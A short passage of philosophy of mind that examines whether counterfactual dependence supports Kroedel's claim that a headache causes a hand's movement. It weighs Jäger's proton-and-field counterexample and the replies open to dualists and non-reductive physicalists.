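Jäger does not apply his argument to the mind, but it seems to affect Kroedel's argument that a headache can cause a hand to move towards an aspirin. Kroedel restricts the dependence principle to causes that precede their effects, but the piece of paper at S is a counterexample to that version too.

The dualist version of Kroedel's argument is especially vulnerable to the proton example. In this version, a law of nature connects the headache with a simultaneous brain state, which leads to the hand's movement. Given that law, the brain state would have been different without the headache, and the hand would have stayed still. Similarly, Gauss's law connects the proton with the distant field, which leads to the printing on the paper. If this kind of dependence does not make the proton a cause of the printing,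 it cannot by itself show that the headache caused the movement.

This does not show that the headache had no effect on the hand. The speed of light prevented the proton's presence at t from affecting the printing, but it does not prevent a headache from affecting a hand a moment later. Jäger also argues that the distant field already had a complete set of causes, and a similar point applies to the hand. But dualists who follow Kroedel accept that the movement has a complete set of physical causes and think that the headache was a cause too, though they need a reason other than dependence to think so.

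Non-reductive physicalists can reply more easily, because they think that a headache and the physical states that realize it are connected necessarily, not just by a law of nature. They could therefore exclude dependence that runs through laws that relate simultaneous events and keep the rest of Kroedel's argument. But they would then have to explain why a necessary connection between simultaneous events can support a causal claim when a connection by law cannot.
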